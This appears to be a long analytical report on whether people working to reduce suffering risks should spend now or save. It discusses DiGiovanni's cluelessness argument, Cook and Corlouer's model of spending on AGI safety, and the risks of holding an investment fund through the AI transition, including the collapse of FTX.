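| Favourable | 1% | 0% | 5 | −0.95 |
| Middling | 0.5% | 0.5% | 30 | −0.20 |
| Middling, with a worse peace | 0.5% | 0.5% | 60 | +0.10 |
| Unfavourable | 0.2% | 1% | 60 | +0.52 |

The project makes war less likely in every row, but its overall effect ranges from preventing 0.95 units of suffering to adding 0.52. DiGiovanni uses Leskelä's distinction between "implementation robustness" and "outcome robustness". The project lacks implementation robustness because a side effect may outweigh the intended one. It would also lack outcome robustness if P could exceed 100, since a peaceful civilisation might create so many more minds that even preventing war would increase suffering.

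DiGiovanni's example is research on controlling AI systems. In one pair of cases, the research makes a future run by rogue AI two percentage points less likely, and half of that probability goes to a future run by benevolent humans. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7 and the human future 2.0, the research does good. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the research does harm. DiGiovanni says these numbers are made up, and argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

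Now suppose the s-risk project also prevents, with certainty, 0.01 units of suffering among animals alive today. This version is better than the original under every set of assumptions, even though their ranges overlap almost completely, so overlap alone doesn't make two options incomparable. But the new version still can't be ranked against doing nothing, because in the worst case it adds 0.51 units of suffering. For the same reason, DiGiovanni thinks a little evidence in a project's favour isn't enough to show that it is better than doing nothing.

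That is also the reply to Tomasik's example of an altruist in 1800. Promoting peace and reflection probably helped people over the next two centuries, but DiGiovanni considers this weak evidence about a future with superintelligent machines and settled galaxies. Even on Earth, the record looks much worse once it includes farmed animals.

### Why waiting does not escape

This argument supports saving only if waiting would improve a patient suffering reducer's knowledge, because growth in her fund doesn't help by itself. If the fund grows 2.36-fold, as in the report's first worked example, and she then buys the same project on the same evidence, a range of −0.52 to +0.95 units of good becomes −1.23 to +2.24. The break-even rule doesn't settle the question either, since the ratio L_T/L_0 means little when both numbers could be negative.

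Learning gave the group a reason to prepare in the earlier value-of-information example, because the group could drop the project after bad news. DiGiovanni describes a case in which even successful learning gives no such reason. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprepared group will eventually take a gamble worth between −10 and +10, while a prepared group will find a project worth between 1 and 2. The project beats doing nothing under every assumption, but the gamble beats the project under assumptions that make the gamble worth 10. By the maximality rule, the group therefore has no reason to prepare, even if preparing is free and the group's values never change.

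Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the rule rather than the value of preparation. DiGiovanni calls the picture oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify thinking more.

### Money, knowledge and members

DiGiovanni also has more practical worries about capacity building and distinguishes work with a large footprint, such as recruiting and campaigning, from work with a small one, such as saving money, choosing a few like-minded allies, and sharing research selectively.

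Saving money seems the least likely way of waiting to backfire. Other donors might copy the saver and withhold money from an urgent project that could have done a great deal of good, even though nobody could have shown that it would. A donor can largely avoid this by keeping quiet about her fund. But she still has to spend the money on something eventually, and then every doubt about direct work will apply again.

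Learning more can lead a person to make worse decisions. Someone who studies an intervention for years will think of it more readily than its alternatives, and may try it when she would otherwise have done something better. Other people can also misuse what she publishes. For example, a study of which threats work best on AI systems would help anyone who wanted to threaten them.

More information can even make an estimate vaguer. This effect is called dilation, and a commenter raised it in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* thread. Suppose a proposition X could have any probability from 1% to 99%, and someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with X. The probability that the coin landed heads is 50%. A reliable witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and X is true, or it landed tails and X is false. The probability of heads now equals the probability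 of X, which could be anything from 1% to 99%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's record offers more support for research, because its work on safe Pareto improvements and unawareness discouraged rash interventions. But by DiGiovanni's standard, nobody can tell whether that made the future better.

A growing movement is the hardest to control, because recruits publish, change jobs and change their minds, and their recruiters cannot undo it. DiGiovanni cites the attention the AI safety movement drew to AI as an example of how such growth can backfire. A larger s-risk movement might similarly teach extortionists which outcomes compassionate people fear most.

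DiGiovanni also objects that the "power" of a set of values has several parts, including influence over governments, access to advanced AI, and bargaining leverage combined with the willingness to use it. A gain in one may cause a larger loss in another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values but make it more likely that nobody controls the result. A movement can hope to repair its mistakes later only if they are reversible and its successors still share its aims.

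### Is learning a safer bet?

The commenter who raised dilation still finds it hard to believe that learning could be unjustified, because it helps with almost every goal and seems to work in much the same way across many fields. The commenter grants that learning sometimes goes wrong, but asks why impartial altruists should be so much less able than everyone else to tell whether it is worthwhile. DiGiovanni answers that the cosmic-scale side effects of any action, including learning, dwarf its intended effects. Another participant asked whether DiGiovanni had ever done anything preferable on impartial grounds, even breathing or thinking a little longer, and DiGiovanni replied, "I think no".

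A July 2026 entry to the Forum's competition for critiques of the argument, *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), used simulated agents to defend learning by doing. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, chose the line of attack from several that the model proposed, and reports having reproduced the results. The result that matters most here can be checked by hand. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per step or enter an unknown one. With probability p, the unknown field is worth 2 units per step. Otherwise the agent loses 50 units and one step's income, and then goes back. Over T steps, exploring gains T units with probability p and loses 51 with probability 1 − p, so it is better when

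p > 51 / (T + 51).

The threshold is 34% for 100 steps and 9% for 500. If the agent knows only that p lies between 15% and 90%, exploring is better over 500 steps for every value in that range, which is enough even for the maximality rule.

The calculation is right, but it generously assumes that one visit reveals everything about the field, that the loss has a known limit, and that the agent knows how much time it has (T). In a comment on *The Learning Trap*, DiGiovanni replied that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the verdict, and that nobody knows T. Not knowing T matters a great deal for s-risks, because with 100 steps exploring is no longer better under every admissible value of p, and people who expect lock-in during the AI transition may have little time to use what they learn.

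### Grading the options

The competition drew 76 essays. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), Elliott Thornley won first prize, while Vinding and a writer called Impartial Partially shared second. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds significantly. Two of them had helped to develop the argument, so the judges' decision is only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

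Vinding's target is the maximality rule. Imagine a group of beings who face lifelong torture, and an action whose expected effect lies somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. The rule gives no reason to prefer this action to doing nothing, which is very hard to accept. Vinding would let justification come in degrees. One of his illustrative formulas, for options that maximality cannot rank, is

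score = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B),

where the midpoints and half-widths are those of each option's range of expected value. In the earlier example, preparing beats the gamble by 1.5/10.5, or 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The project to prevent war scores 0.29 against doing nothing.

These verdicts depend on guesses about the ends of the ranges. If the worst value of P in the war example is 100 instead of 60, the project's score falls from 0.29 to about −0.03. DiGiovanni raises this problem in general terms and sees no reason to think that the good end of such a range is further from zero than the bad end. Grading therefore helps in lopsided cases like the torture example, but most s-risk projects don't look lopsided.

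Vinding thinks capacity building withstands the unawareness argument. Past surprises count most against projects that depend on one particular theory of cause and effect, and least against money and knowledge that people can redirect after the next surprise. He therefore recommends improving estimates and building up flexible resources, including people. This is the best available defence of patience against the argument, and it is stronger for savings and private research than for recruitment. DiGiovanni is unconvinced, because any of the three could still have large, unforeseen effects on lock-in.

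Thornley accepts the maximality rule for the sake of argument and shows that it permits more comparisons than DiGiovanni allows. Suppose a donor has no idea whether some proposition is true. One project saves 100 people if it is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one person for certain. Neither of the first two beats the third under every assumption. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two, she saves 50 people in expectation whether or not the proposition is true. Splitting her money evenly between them would do the same if their benefits rise in proportion to funding.

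Few real projects offset each other so neatly. Thornley proposed a test to show that many everyday options resemble the safe project, but conceded in the discussion that it did not work. His rule also leaves timing open, because it permits any option that is the single best under some defensible set of assumptions. Saving everything could be best if a long open period follows the AI transition, and spending everything could be best if lock-in is close.

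### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Another response is to act on the effects one can judge and "bracket" the rest. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed two versions of this in 2025, and Impartial Partially describes both in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026). In the bottom-up version, one ignores every individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, one looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear.

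The bottom-up and top-down versions can disagree. Suppose Ann loses 1 unit from an action. Under one set of assumptions, Bob gains 10 and Carl loses 2. Under another, Bob loses 2 and Carl gains 10. Nobody can say whether Bob or Carl gains, so the bottom-up version counts only Ann and rejects the action. The top-down version accepts it because the three together gain 7 either way. Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruists owe their concern to individuals rather than to totals.

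Bracketing would move most suffering reducers away from s-risks. Their work could help or harm any particular being in the far future, so bracketing sets those beings aside but still counts animals on farms today. It also removes most of the reason to save for the AI transition, though saving for a few years to help farmed animals more effectively might still be justified. DiGiovanni doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would give much guidance even about present problems, because saving a life today is also good for some far-future people and bad for others.

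Vinding had earlier suggested giving, say, 95% of one's moral weight to a view that counts all consequences and 5% to one that counts only those people can realistically assess. If the first view gives no guidance, people can follow the second. In one of his toy models, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years, which leaves room for waiting decades. Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* adds a fallback for people who find no guidance in consequences. For example, a general who could stop his soldiers from torturing people should do so, whatever the effects a thousand years later.

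### Accepting, rejecting or doubting the argument

A suffering reducer who accepts the argument has no impartial reason to fund work on s-risks or to save for it. She has no impartial reason to stop either, because doing nothing is just as hard to compare with the alternatives, so she has to decide using her other values. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) develops this approach, in which a person sets aside moral views that don't favor any option and follows those that do. Compassion for beings who are suffering now is an obvious candidate, and it gives her little reason to save her money for decades.

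DiGiovanni points out in *Cluelessness* (2026) that someone who rejects the argument needs to know which step she rejects. If she thinks people must always form a best guess, she can go back to the break-even rule with single numbers, but she has to include the strange considerations along with the familiar ones. If she accepts the ranges but thinks they don't apply to cautious steps such as saving, she has a case for patience that does not extend to most direct work. If she objects to counting effects that nobody can assess, she should probably work on present suffering.

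Someone unsure whether DiGiovanni's argument is right can choose between plans that differ only in their distant effects by considering what follows if it is wrong, because if it is right, impartial concern gives her no reason to reject either plan. The replies to the argument then give her more reason to choose quiet savings and selectively shared research than rapid recruitment and irreversible interventions. She could also spend part of her budget on relieving present suffering, which her other values support whether or not the argument is sound.

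She could also fund research on the argument itself. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where crucial new considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods stay reliable when such discoveries are more frequent. These tests can begin now, and they could show whether any method is reliable enough to justify narrowing the ranges.

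## Cook and Corlouer's model of how fast to spend

The break-even rule compares spending now with spending at one later date, but funders have to decide how much to spend every year without knowing which year will be decisive. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was no more than 3%.

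### How the model works

One funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year she spends some of it on research, some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence is the degree of control she has over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or laws. Let M be her money in millions of dollars, R and I her stocks of research and influence, and x_R and x_I her yearly spending on each. With Cook's own guesses filled in, the yearly changes are

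change in M = rM − x_R − x_I

change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The exponents on spending are below 1, so returns diminish. Doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more influence. Research loses half its value in 23 years as it goes out of date. Influence loses half in less than three years, because the companies where the funder has contacts may fall behind others. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, but c falls as other groups compete for developers' attention. Cook guessed that a dollar would eventually buy a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015.

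The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness,

S = (γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where γ is the weight on research and ρ sets how easily one stock can replace the other. Cook chose ρ = 0.3, which lets a funder make up for some missing influence with extra research. If ρ were very negative, the scarcer stock would limit everything. The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives at a given moment, is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

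Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

The constants l and S₀ reflect how hard the problem is. The curve's S shape affects timing a good deal, because an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success 6.5 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 4%. A funder at the bottom of the curve may therefore want to save until she can afford enough preparedness to reach the steeper part.

She doesn't know when AGI will arrive. She therefore weights Q at each time t by the probability density p(t) that AGI arrives then, discounts by a rate d of 2% a year for other catastrophes, and maximises

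U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

Because no formula gives the best spending schedule, a program searches for it and may miss it. Users can set about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to taking at least five minutes over each guess, "sometimes no more".

### What it recommended in 2022

The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022.

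| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These figures are approximate, and the post gives values between 5% and 9% for the two later hard cases. A harder problem raises the spending rate if AGI is close but lowers it if AGI is decades away, because the funder then has time to save until her money can affect the odds.

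The loss from spending at the wrong rate also varies. Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with spending 4% of capital every year, split evenly between research and influence. At medium difficulty, the best schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% with a 2030 median and by 12% with a 2050 median. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it raised the chance by less than 2%, because 4% was close to the best rate.

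Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges and simulated many combinations. Among rules that spend the same share every year, 4–6% did best. Among rules that change the rate once, the best spent about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulations used few samples, but for someone unsure of most of the inputs, their results are probably a better guide than the 35% figure.

Some of the money spent in this model pays for capacity building, so a high spending rate is not quite an urgent strategy. The paper's alternate model separates capacity building from direct work. A group's capacity is its stock of skills, people, money and trust, which grows by itself at 40% a year at first and 20% eventually. The group can use up some of this capacity on direct work, which loses almost two-thirds of its value within two years. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the group should use 5–10% of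 its capacity each year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should use at most about 3% at first and make its greatest effort around the time it expects AGI. So the same beliefs can support spending money quickly while holding back most direct work.

### Why a late rush buys less

With an exponent of 0.3, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in a single year, before counting interest and decay. This is the main reason in the model to start early even when the date is uncertain.

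Cook expected a last-minute rush to go even worse. The model can include a "fire alarm", a period when the funder knows that AGI is imminent and can spend part of what she has left. Cook set the exponent for research in that period at 0.05, which means that ten times the money would buy only 12% more research. People might panic, the useful experiments might take place only inside secure laboratories, and researchers who expect the world to change within months may not care much about salaries. But everyone would know what AGI looked like, and developers might be more willing to listen.

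Even so, an alarm that let the funder spend 10% of her money over six months raised the expected chance of success by 36%, and one that let her spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Philip Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model, which makes the value of late spending depend on the unit of money. If money is measured in millions of dollars, spending $100 million a year produces 100^0.3 = 4.0 units of research in normal times and 100^0.05 = 1.3 after the alarm, so spending is about a third as productive after the alarm. If money is measured in billions, the same spending produces 0.50 units in normal times and 0.89 after the alarm, so it is almost twice as productive after the alarm. Cook accepted the criticism and said that he had not recomputed the results. The mistake does not affect the rates in the table, which are for the case with no alarm.

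AI labour could make late money much more productive than Cook assumed. If a donor can buy research from AI systems instead of hiring people, doubling the budget may come close to doubling the research. With an exponent of 0.9, ten years of steady spending would beat a one-year rush by only 26%. In their Forethought discussion, MacAskill and Davidson argue for saving because they expect AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck that makes organisations hard to expand, and because they expect unusually good bargains for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. However, MacAskill worries that giving large sums well may require real-world lessons that must come one after another, which AI labour could not speed up. Both also consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and nearly all suffering reducers are small donors.

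Manifund objects that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors learn to give well by giving and then checking the results. It also finds it odd to wait until AI is far more capable and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, since people may have little control left to protect by then.

For work on s-risks, money may be easier to supply late than experience. Even if funders can hire AI researchers, someone still needs the experience to decide what they should study, judge their answers, and persuade developers to use the good ones.

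### What has changed since 2022

Some of the model's inputs went out of date almost at once. Cook estimated the wealth of the effective altruism community at $32.3 billion and assumed that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI risk. More than half of the wealth, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the post appeared. The model's starting growth rate of 20% a year came from the same estimate. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the community's wealth had grown by only 6–7% a year since 2015. In the model, slower growth lowers the best spending rate but leaves it above what funders were then spending.

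New money has since replaced the loss many times over. In spring 2026, estimates of what donors could give to AI safety ranged from about $40 billion to $100 billion, mostly in Anthropic shares that their owners could not yet freely sell. Nonprofits in the field were spending about $1 billion a year, or 1–2.5% of the estimated total.

So much new money strengthens Manifund's case for giving early. In its example, a donor's $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If she waits until it has grown tenfold, her $10 billion may be only 1% of what donors give that year. This case is weaker for s-risks if the new donors mostly fund other work on AI safety, because s-risk research could then stay as neglected as it is now, and a saver would lose much less by waiting.

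Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The milestone is demanding, since AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. People at AI companies tend to expect powerful AI far earlier, often before 2030. Forecasters who extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programming at those companies expect that it will be able to replace their human programmers by about 2028 if nothing slows development, but this is a narrower milestone.

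The survey's experts may have underestimated near-term AI progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The 2022 table can be applied now by counting the years until AGI arrives. Its three medians were then about 8, 18 and 28 years away. The survey's median becomes roughly 2057 once its 20% chance of no AGI this century is included. That is about 31 years away, which suggests spending 10% a year at medium difficulty. Ord's median of 2038 is about 12 years away, between the first two columns, and suggests a little over 20%. A median of 2030 is now closer than any in the table, so the rate would be above 30%. All three rates rely on Cook's other guesses from 2022, including the growth of money.

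A funder need not revise her spending schedule with every new forecast. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) compared a forecast with a 2027 median and one with a 2039 median. A funder who switched from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one gained about 40% by changing her schedule, and a funder who switched the other way gained about 20%. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the forecasts made little difference, because the best schedule for an uncertain funder is already a compromise between the two.

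She can also choose work that will still be useful if her forecast is wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can later turn to other problems. Some preparation for a late arrival, such as building up AI safety research in China, also has to begin now because it will take a long time.

### Other models of the same choice

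The model's assumption of a single funder matters less when everyone in a field has similar aims. Trammell objected that a donor who controls only part of the budget must consider how other funders will respond, as in his own model of patient and impatient funders. This makes it a game theory problem, which soon becomes too hard to solve with so many variables. He thought the approach was largely sound for someone who could allocate the whole budget, but that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

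Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was probably its treatment of outside research. In the model, the stock of research grows only through the funder's own spending. If academics and companies would do most of the work anyway, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters.

How fast to spend also depends heavily on what money can do after AGI arrives. In an earlier model by Dickens, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors choose a spending rate once a decade and value the money they have left after AGI by its logarithm. In a draft where leftover money had no value, donors spent far more each decade, and sometimes everything at once. In both versions, donors spent faster when they expected AGI sooner. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI, which favours faster giving.

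Newer models cover AI developers, who can devote far more to safety than donors can. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which a fixed 5% share of a laboratory's computing power can do twice as much after six months as at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should pause to do safety research. Later research can use stronger models, and its results have less time to go out of date. If stronger models doubled productivity, and 80% of the later results stayed useful compared with 50% of the earlier ones, the later pause would leave 3.2 times as much useful knowledge. But that knowledge would come too late to reduce any danger between the two dates. Waiting is better only if the extra protection afterwards outweighs the protection lost in the meantime, after accounting for any change in danger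 during the pause itself.

### An illustration for suffering risks

Cook and Corlouer's project began as a question about s-risk funding, most of which came from one large funder. Their assumptions of a single funder and little outside research therefore fit s-risks better than they fit AI safety as a whole. They estimated that the AI s-risk community was spending about 3% of its capital a year.

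A much simpler version of the model shows which features of s-risks would change that rate. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that research helps only if it exists when a decisive period begins, and that savings are worthless from then on. Let a be the yearly chance that this period begins, d the discount rate, r the return after inflation and η the exponent on spending. If the benefit is proportional to the stock of research, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

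(a + d − ηr) / (1 − η).

A postponed dollar earns r but faces the combined risk a + d. A low η gives the funder a reason to spread her spending evenly, and as η approaches zero the formula becomes Trammell's rule of spending a share equal to the discount rate. With d = 2%, r = 5%, η = 0.3 and a median date of 2038, a is 5.8% and the best spending rate is 9.0%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

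| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending rate at the start |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0% |
| Median date 2030 | 25.5% |
| Median date 2057 | 3.9% |
| Median date 2100 | 2.1% |
| Work has a constant 30% chance of doing harm | 9.0% |
| Chance of harm falls from 30% to 20% over ten years | 6.0% |
| Chance of harm falls from 40% to 20% over ten years | 2.8% |
| Small field where returns diminish slowly (η = 0.6) | 11.9% |
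| Small field that cannot hire quickly (η = 0.1) | 8.1% |

The best spending rate depends most on the median date. Moving that date from 2057 to 2030 raises the best rate more than sixfold, and people who follow AI closely defend dates across that whole range. A spending rate of 3% would be best only if the median were about 43 years away.

A constant chance of harm has no effect on timing. If harmful projects do as much damage as good ones do good, a 30% chance of harm cuts the value of every dollar by 60%, whenever the funder spends it. Above 50%, she should not fund the work at any date. The chance of harm affects the schedule only if it falls over time. The effect can then be large, because a fall from 40% to 20% triples the expected value of each project. Even if learning reduced the chance of harm that much, a median date of 2030 would keep the best spending rate at about 13%. The calculation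 assumes that this learning does not depend on what the funder spends.

The size of the field has a smaller effect here, but the simple version of the model leaves out the S-shaped curve. In the full model, a funder with a tenth of the money saves more at first because she cannot yet reach the steep part of the curve. With a thousandth of the money ($4 million), the expected chance of success falls from 32% to about 3%, and most of that 3% comes from luck and work already done. A small s-risk group would be in the same position if it needed a large programme to have any effect, but persuading a few developers to drop a rule that blocks SPIs may cost far less.

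Different s-risks call for different spending rates. With these numbers, a suffering reducer who expects AI conflict around 2038 and decisions about space settlement around 2100 would spend their budget for work on AI conflict about four times as fast as their budget for work on space settlement. The slower rate makes sense only if the space budget can still buy something after the AI transition.

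## An investment fund held through the AI transition

Spending slowly on space settlement work makes sense only if savings survive the AI transition and can still buy something afterwards. Suppose a suffering reducer puts $10 million into a global share index at the end of 2026, to spend on s-risk work in 2050. At 5% a year after inflation, she would have $32 million by then. But AI could make the return on shares much higher or lower, a government could seize her shares, or she could lose them if her broker failed. Even if she keeps the money, there may be nobody willing to sell her anything that affects suffering.

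### Why AI could raise the return on capital

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive except labour, such as buildings, machines and software. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why capital has earned steady returns and might earn much more after AI. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so extra capital earns less unless there are extra people to use it.

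How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when their relative costs change. The table shows the effect of doubling capital, with the workforce unchanged, in a simple economy where capital initially receives 30% of income.

| Elasticity of substitution | Return on each unit of capital | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|
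| 0.5 | falls 65% | falls 31% |
| 2 | falls 21% | rises 59% |
| Capital can do all the work | unchanged | doubles |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners as a group lose by accumulating more. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put the real figure well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree that this was true in the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates. They expect this to change once AI and robots can do every job, because machines could then build more machines without running short of workers. Interest rates would then probably be many times higher than 5%.

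The old estimates cannot settle the question, since they describe tools that need people to operate them. A better objection is that people may grow tired of what machines make. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human work L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction here, and human work only one. If L stays at 1, workers receive 9% of all income when K is 1 and 99% when K is 10, because people then have nearly all the machine-made goods they want and will pay almost nothing for more. Owners of machines would then be poor compared with workers. This would trouble a suffering reducer less than other investors, since she mostly wants to buy research by AI, which would also be cheap. Forethought still expects typical wages to fall to a small fraction of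 their present level relative to GDP.

Full automation may also come too late for her. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. AI has advanced quickly since then, and partial automation could raise profits much sooner. But the argument for very high returns depends on removing the need for human labour almost completely.

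### Why ordinary shares might miss the gains

A global index includes only publicly traded companies. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and loses value if its owner reveals the details. Large investors can examine such firms privately, which small investors usually cannot do.

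A fund could grow far less if it misses a few companies. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude just before the transition, after which everyone earns the same return and the distribution of wealth hardly changes. Suppose AI companies make up a tenth of the fund, and their shares rise 50-fold while all others double. The fund then grows 6.8-fold. If those companies stay private and the fund holds none of them, it only doubles.

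Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that human owners would stay in charge of a competitive AI economy even if they owned everything at the start. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay summarises the reasoning: rapid change creates new kinds of capital, an index cannot include them efficiently because outsiders know too little about them, and AI systems will know more than human investors. The commenter expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

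The history of railways gives some reason to diversify the fund. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded goods, and relatively little went to the companies that built the lines. If AI follows the same pattern, an index of ordinary firms that use AI could do better than a portfolio of AI developers.

Even a fund that owns the right companies might have to sell at a bad time. In a standard formula, a share's price is its dividend divided by the gap between the return that investors demand and the growth rate of dividends. A $2 dividend and a gap of 4 percentage points give a price of $50. If the dividend doubles but the gap widens to 10 points, the price falls to $40. An investor who can wait will benefit from reinvesting at the higher rate, but a suffering reducer with an urgent opportunity would have to sell at the lower price.

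Technology stocks can fall sharply and by very different amounts, as they did in autumn 2026. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 was down 5.9% during trading on 5 November and on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. An index of semiconductor companies fell by as much as 11.2%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, had lost half their value or more since early October, but Amazon and Alphabet fell by only 2–2.5% that day.

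Falls of this size matter little over 24 years unless the fund owns mostly the worst-hit companies. A fund growing at 5% a year recovers from a 10% fall in about two years and from a 50% fall in about 14 years.

The reasons for the fall may matter more, because they show that voters can reduce the return on AI a good deal without taxing or seizing shares. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would stall the construction of data centres, and UBS analysts estimated that pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also connected the fall to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier.

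### Polaris Ventures and the collapse of FTX

Polaris Ventures, one of the main funders of s-risk work, has already experienced larger swings. It was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research until July 2022 and had the Center on Long-Term Risk as an adviser. Its co-founder Ruairi Donnelly had been chief of staff at FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and chaired the Center on Long-Term Risk's board in 2022.

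Some of the foundation's money came from FTX's digital token, according to a bankruptcy news summary, ABI's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*. Donnelly took $562,000 of his salary in tokens at 5 cents each and had all 11.2 million sent to the foundation, which made millions of dollars by selling tokens after public trading opened at $1. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer says that the tokens were unpaid wages, not FTX's money, and that nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct.

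CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the foundation's profit at $150 million. Selling the tokens at $1 each would have raised only about $11 million, so either most of them sold for much more or the $150 million includes other gains.

The fund's value rose and fell sharply even before FTX failed. According to the EA Forum's reference page, it had about $45 million in late 2020, $550 million in September 2021 and $200 million in July 2022. Most of the $550 million was in assets that were hard to sell, and valuations of such assets can be unreliable. Dickens notes in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* that the average private equity firm reported no change in value in 2022, while shares in large American companies fell by more than 20%.

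When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Polaris had about $30 million stuck in an account there, or 15% of the fund's July assets. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which had depended heavily on Polaris, announced its funding shortfall soon afterwards. The two events were probably connected, but the Center's review doesn't mention Polaris or FTX.

FTX's effect on other charities is clearer. Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion. His Future Fund had awarded $160 million in grants by September 2022. Its staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy and said the fund would probably not honour its promises, according to ABI (2023).

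Charities could also lose money they had already received. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that two charities together paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Someone who had spent an FTX grant immediately, as an urgent strategy recommends, might still have had to raise the same amount again to repay it.

Polaris survived and now operates as Macroscopic Ventures. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and says it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. It invested early in Anthropic, in funding rounds that were closed to public index funds. The imagined index fund would therefore have missed the Anthropic shares, though it would also have avoided the frozen account.

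### Taxes, inflation and forced loans

Governments that urgently needed money have taken large amounts from investors. During the First World War, Britain taxed "excess" profits, those above a pre-war standard, at 50% from 1915 and 80% from 1917. In the Second World War, the rate reached 100% in Britain and 95% in the United States. Britain also collected compulsory loans alongside income tax from 1941 and finished repaying them only in the 1970s, by which time inflation had removed most of their value.

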